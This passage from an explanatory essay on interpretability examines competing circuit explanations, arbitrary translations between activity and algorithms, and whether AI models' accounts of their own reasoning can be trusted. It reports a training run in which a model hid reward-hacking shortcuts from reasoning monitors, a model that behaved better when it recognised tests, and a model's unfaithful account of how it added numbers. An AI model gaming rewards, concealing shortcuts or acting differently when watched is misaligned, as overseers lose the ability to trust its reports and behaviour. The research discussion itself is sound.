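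These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits may differ by only one unimportant connection, and a circuit that works in isolation may not be what the whole network relies on. But Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour to be explained and the standard an explanation had to meet, so the competing explanations cannot all be answers to different questions.

The problem also grows with the network. As layer width increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

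The problem also arises outside such searches. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published studies of networks that had learned the same algorithmic task. Each study seemed to give a valid explanation of the same model, but the mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

### A translation that does all the work

In the XOR network, each term of an explanation corresponded to one unit. Real networks often spread a quantity over many units, so researchers look for a mathematical translation between the network's activity and the terms of the explanation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network under fairly mild assumptions.

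Suppose a layer has a single unit, whose activity on the four XOR inputs is 0.31, 0.74, 0.52 and 0.18. These numbers may mean nothing, but they identify the input because they are all different. A translation can list what each one stands for: 0.31 is "OR off, AND off", 0.74 is "OR on, AND off", and so on. For the swap test, the translation also has to turn "OR on, AND off" back into activity, and any activity that makes the network give the required output will do. The translation then computes OR and AND, and the network contributes little beyond a label for each input.

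Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", which an algorithm might find by picking the name that appears only once. With a powerful enough translation, this kind of explanation passed the swap test 100 percent of the time in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also fitted trained models that were too small to do the task.

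Restricting translations to weighted sums avoids the problem. But this assumes that networks store information in a form that weighted sums can extract, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks don't always do so. They also see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be. Researchers prefer simple probes because of the same worry.

Freeborn's measure of compression counts the bits needed for a hypothesis and its corrections, and one partial answer is to count the bits in the translation as well. A translation that lists every input would then need as many bits as a list of answers. This would be hard to measure for a translation that is itself a neural network, but researchers can more easily run the same search on a network with random weights. If the explanation fits that network equally well, the fit is no evidence about what training produced. Sutter and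 colleagues found that as training went on, simpler translations were enough for a perfect score, so the fit does seem to reflect something in the trained network once the translation is limited.

### Asking the network

We can also ask a language model how it reached an answer, and its explanation may be true or false. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, how it had added 36 and 59.

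Beckmann and Queloz took their example of a patchwork from this work. One path estimates that the total is near 92, while another finds the last digit. The cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model finds the last digit from what is in effect a memorised addition table for single digits, with one entry that gives 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

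When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the same two paths were active when it gave the answer in this conversation, and they found no sign of carrying. The reply saves the appearance because it describes a method that would have given the right answer.

Lindsey and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the mismatch. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the carrying method they learned at school. It learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights to make its answers more accurate, and nothing in that process required its explanation to match its method.

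Lindsey and colleagues say that the transcoder's version offers only hypotheses about the model, and that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They therefore tested some of these hypotheses on the model itself. The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of the volume is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the entry to find the last digit, but it does not rule out further steps between the entry and the answer that the transcoder skipped.

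Because the transcoder tends to merge two steps into one, an intermediate step that it does show is unlikely to be an artefact. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The transcoder showed the model going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became "Sacramento".

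### Reasoning written under pressure

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike Claude's remark about carrying, this text may be part of the mechanism and not just a report on it, because the model can use what it has written. Researchers often read it to check whether a model is cheating.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how training can make such reasoning less informative. The relevant passage, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that its developers did not intend. In one small training run, the model's written reasoning could affect its score. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts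 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If shortcuts increased in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the decline. The run that showed the decline was not part of any model Google released.

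Most of the shortcuts still appeared in the model's reasoning at the end of the run, so the reasoning remained useful to read. But how well it explained the model's behaviour depended on how the developers had trained the model, and nobody could have judged that from the text alone.

### Is prediction and control enough?

Some researchers think an explanation of a network need only help people predict and steer it. Méloux and colleagues cite van Fraassen as a source for this view, which resembles the ability account. They mention a dispute about interventions that work by activating "dormant" pathways, parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't use. Critics said the resulting explanations misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network.

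Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the fullest case for this approach. The company's interpretability team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely but found progress disappointing. It now recommends choosing a practical task and judging methods by how well they do on it. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders but redescribe a layer's activity rather than imitate its calculation. It measured progress by how closely the redescription matched the original activity, but in retrospect could not say how much a given improvement in that score mattered. The team learned more from trying a practical task. It had expected classifiers built on the autoencoder's readable units to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not.

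Their main example of success is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 percent, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's activity associated with that recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They had repaired a test that no longer measured what it was supposed to, while understanding very little of how the model worked.

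Olah holds that mechanistic faithfulness, whether an explanation describes the mechanism the network actually uses, is central to explaining networks, because a different mechanism may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network without an explanation to an oracle, which people can trust only on the basis of its track record. An explanation that merely matches the network's outputs has the same limitation, since the only evidence for it is that it has matched them so far.

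Pragmatists and advocates of reverse-engineering share some ground. Google DeepMind's team wants reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several. It also accepts tasks that test understanding directly, such as predicting what an intervention will do. Its opponents' best argument concerns unfamiliar inputs, which pragmatists also care about.

They still differ over explanations that agree with the network on every input, just as the two sorting programs agree with each other. Which program is running makes no difference to someone who only wants a sorted list, but it does matter to someone who stops the program halfway, repairs it, or wants to know whether it compared two particular numbers. Similarly, how Claude adds matters little to someone who only wants the total, but a great deal to someone who wants to know whether Claude's accounts of its own reasoning can be trusted.

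The Sonnet example also required a few true claims about the model's workings. For the 8 percent figure to show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, the subtraction must have removed the suspicion and done little else. If it also disrupted the model's judgement, some of the bad behaviour was a side effect. Google DeepMind recognises this as a central difficulty in such work. A pragmatist therefore doesn't need a complete explanation, but does need some true claims about what the intervention changed.

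### Choosing between explanations

Evidence from inside the network rules out the most explanations when it concerns parts that an explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that anyone who omits a component should have to show that it makes no difference. In the network with two XORs, this requirement would rule out the cross-layer transcoder's explanation, which assigns no role to the second layer, because disabling that layer's only unit stops the network from producing the right answer. In the network that fits both ways of building XOR, supporters of each explanation would have to account for the layer that the other explanation relies on.

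Simplicity is less reliable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that any small change would lower the score

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. They call a change made only to rescue an explanation an "epicycle". Olah's memorising unit fails this test. It makes the description of the network longer, and on inputs such as 1, 1, 0 it makes it less accurate. The transcoder's training favoured it anyway, because the penalty counted the units active on each input and not the length of the whole explanation.

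Whether simplicity favours the right explanation depends on which data the explanation has to fit. If the data are only Claude's correct sums, carrying is a short and perfectly accurate explanation, while the two-path method that Claude actually seems to use is longer and clumsier, so simplicity would favour the false account. The two-path explanation does better only when the data include the model's internal activity and its responses to interventions. Even then, simplicity cannot always decide between explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more unit than its rival.

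The best-supported explanations combine several kinds of evidence. For modular addition, the network's activity, its scores and the effects of disabling its parts all fit the circle method. Few explanations of language models have been tested so thoroughly, and it is unclear whether it will be easier to choose between explanations in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of rival explanations fell when they trained a network on more logical operations at once, but there was no clear further drop beyond four operations. A language model learns a very large number of tasks, which should limit the ways of explaining any one of them, but it also has far more units from which an explanation could be built.
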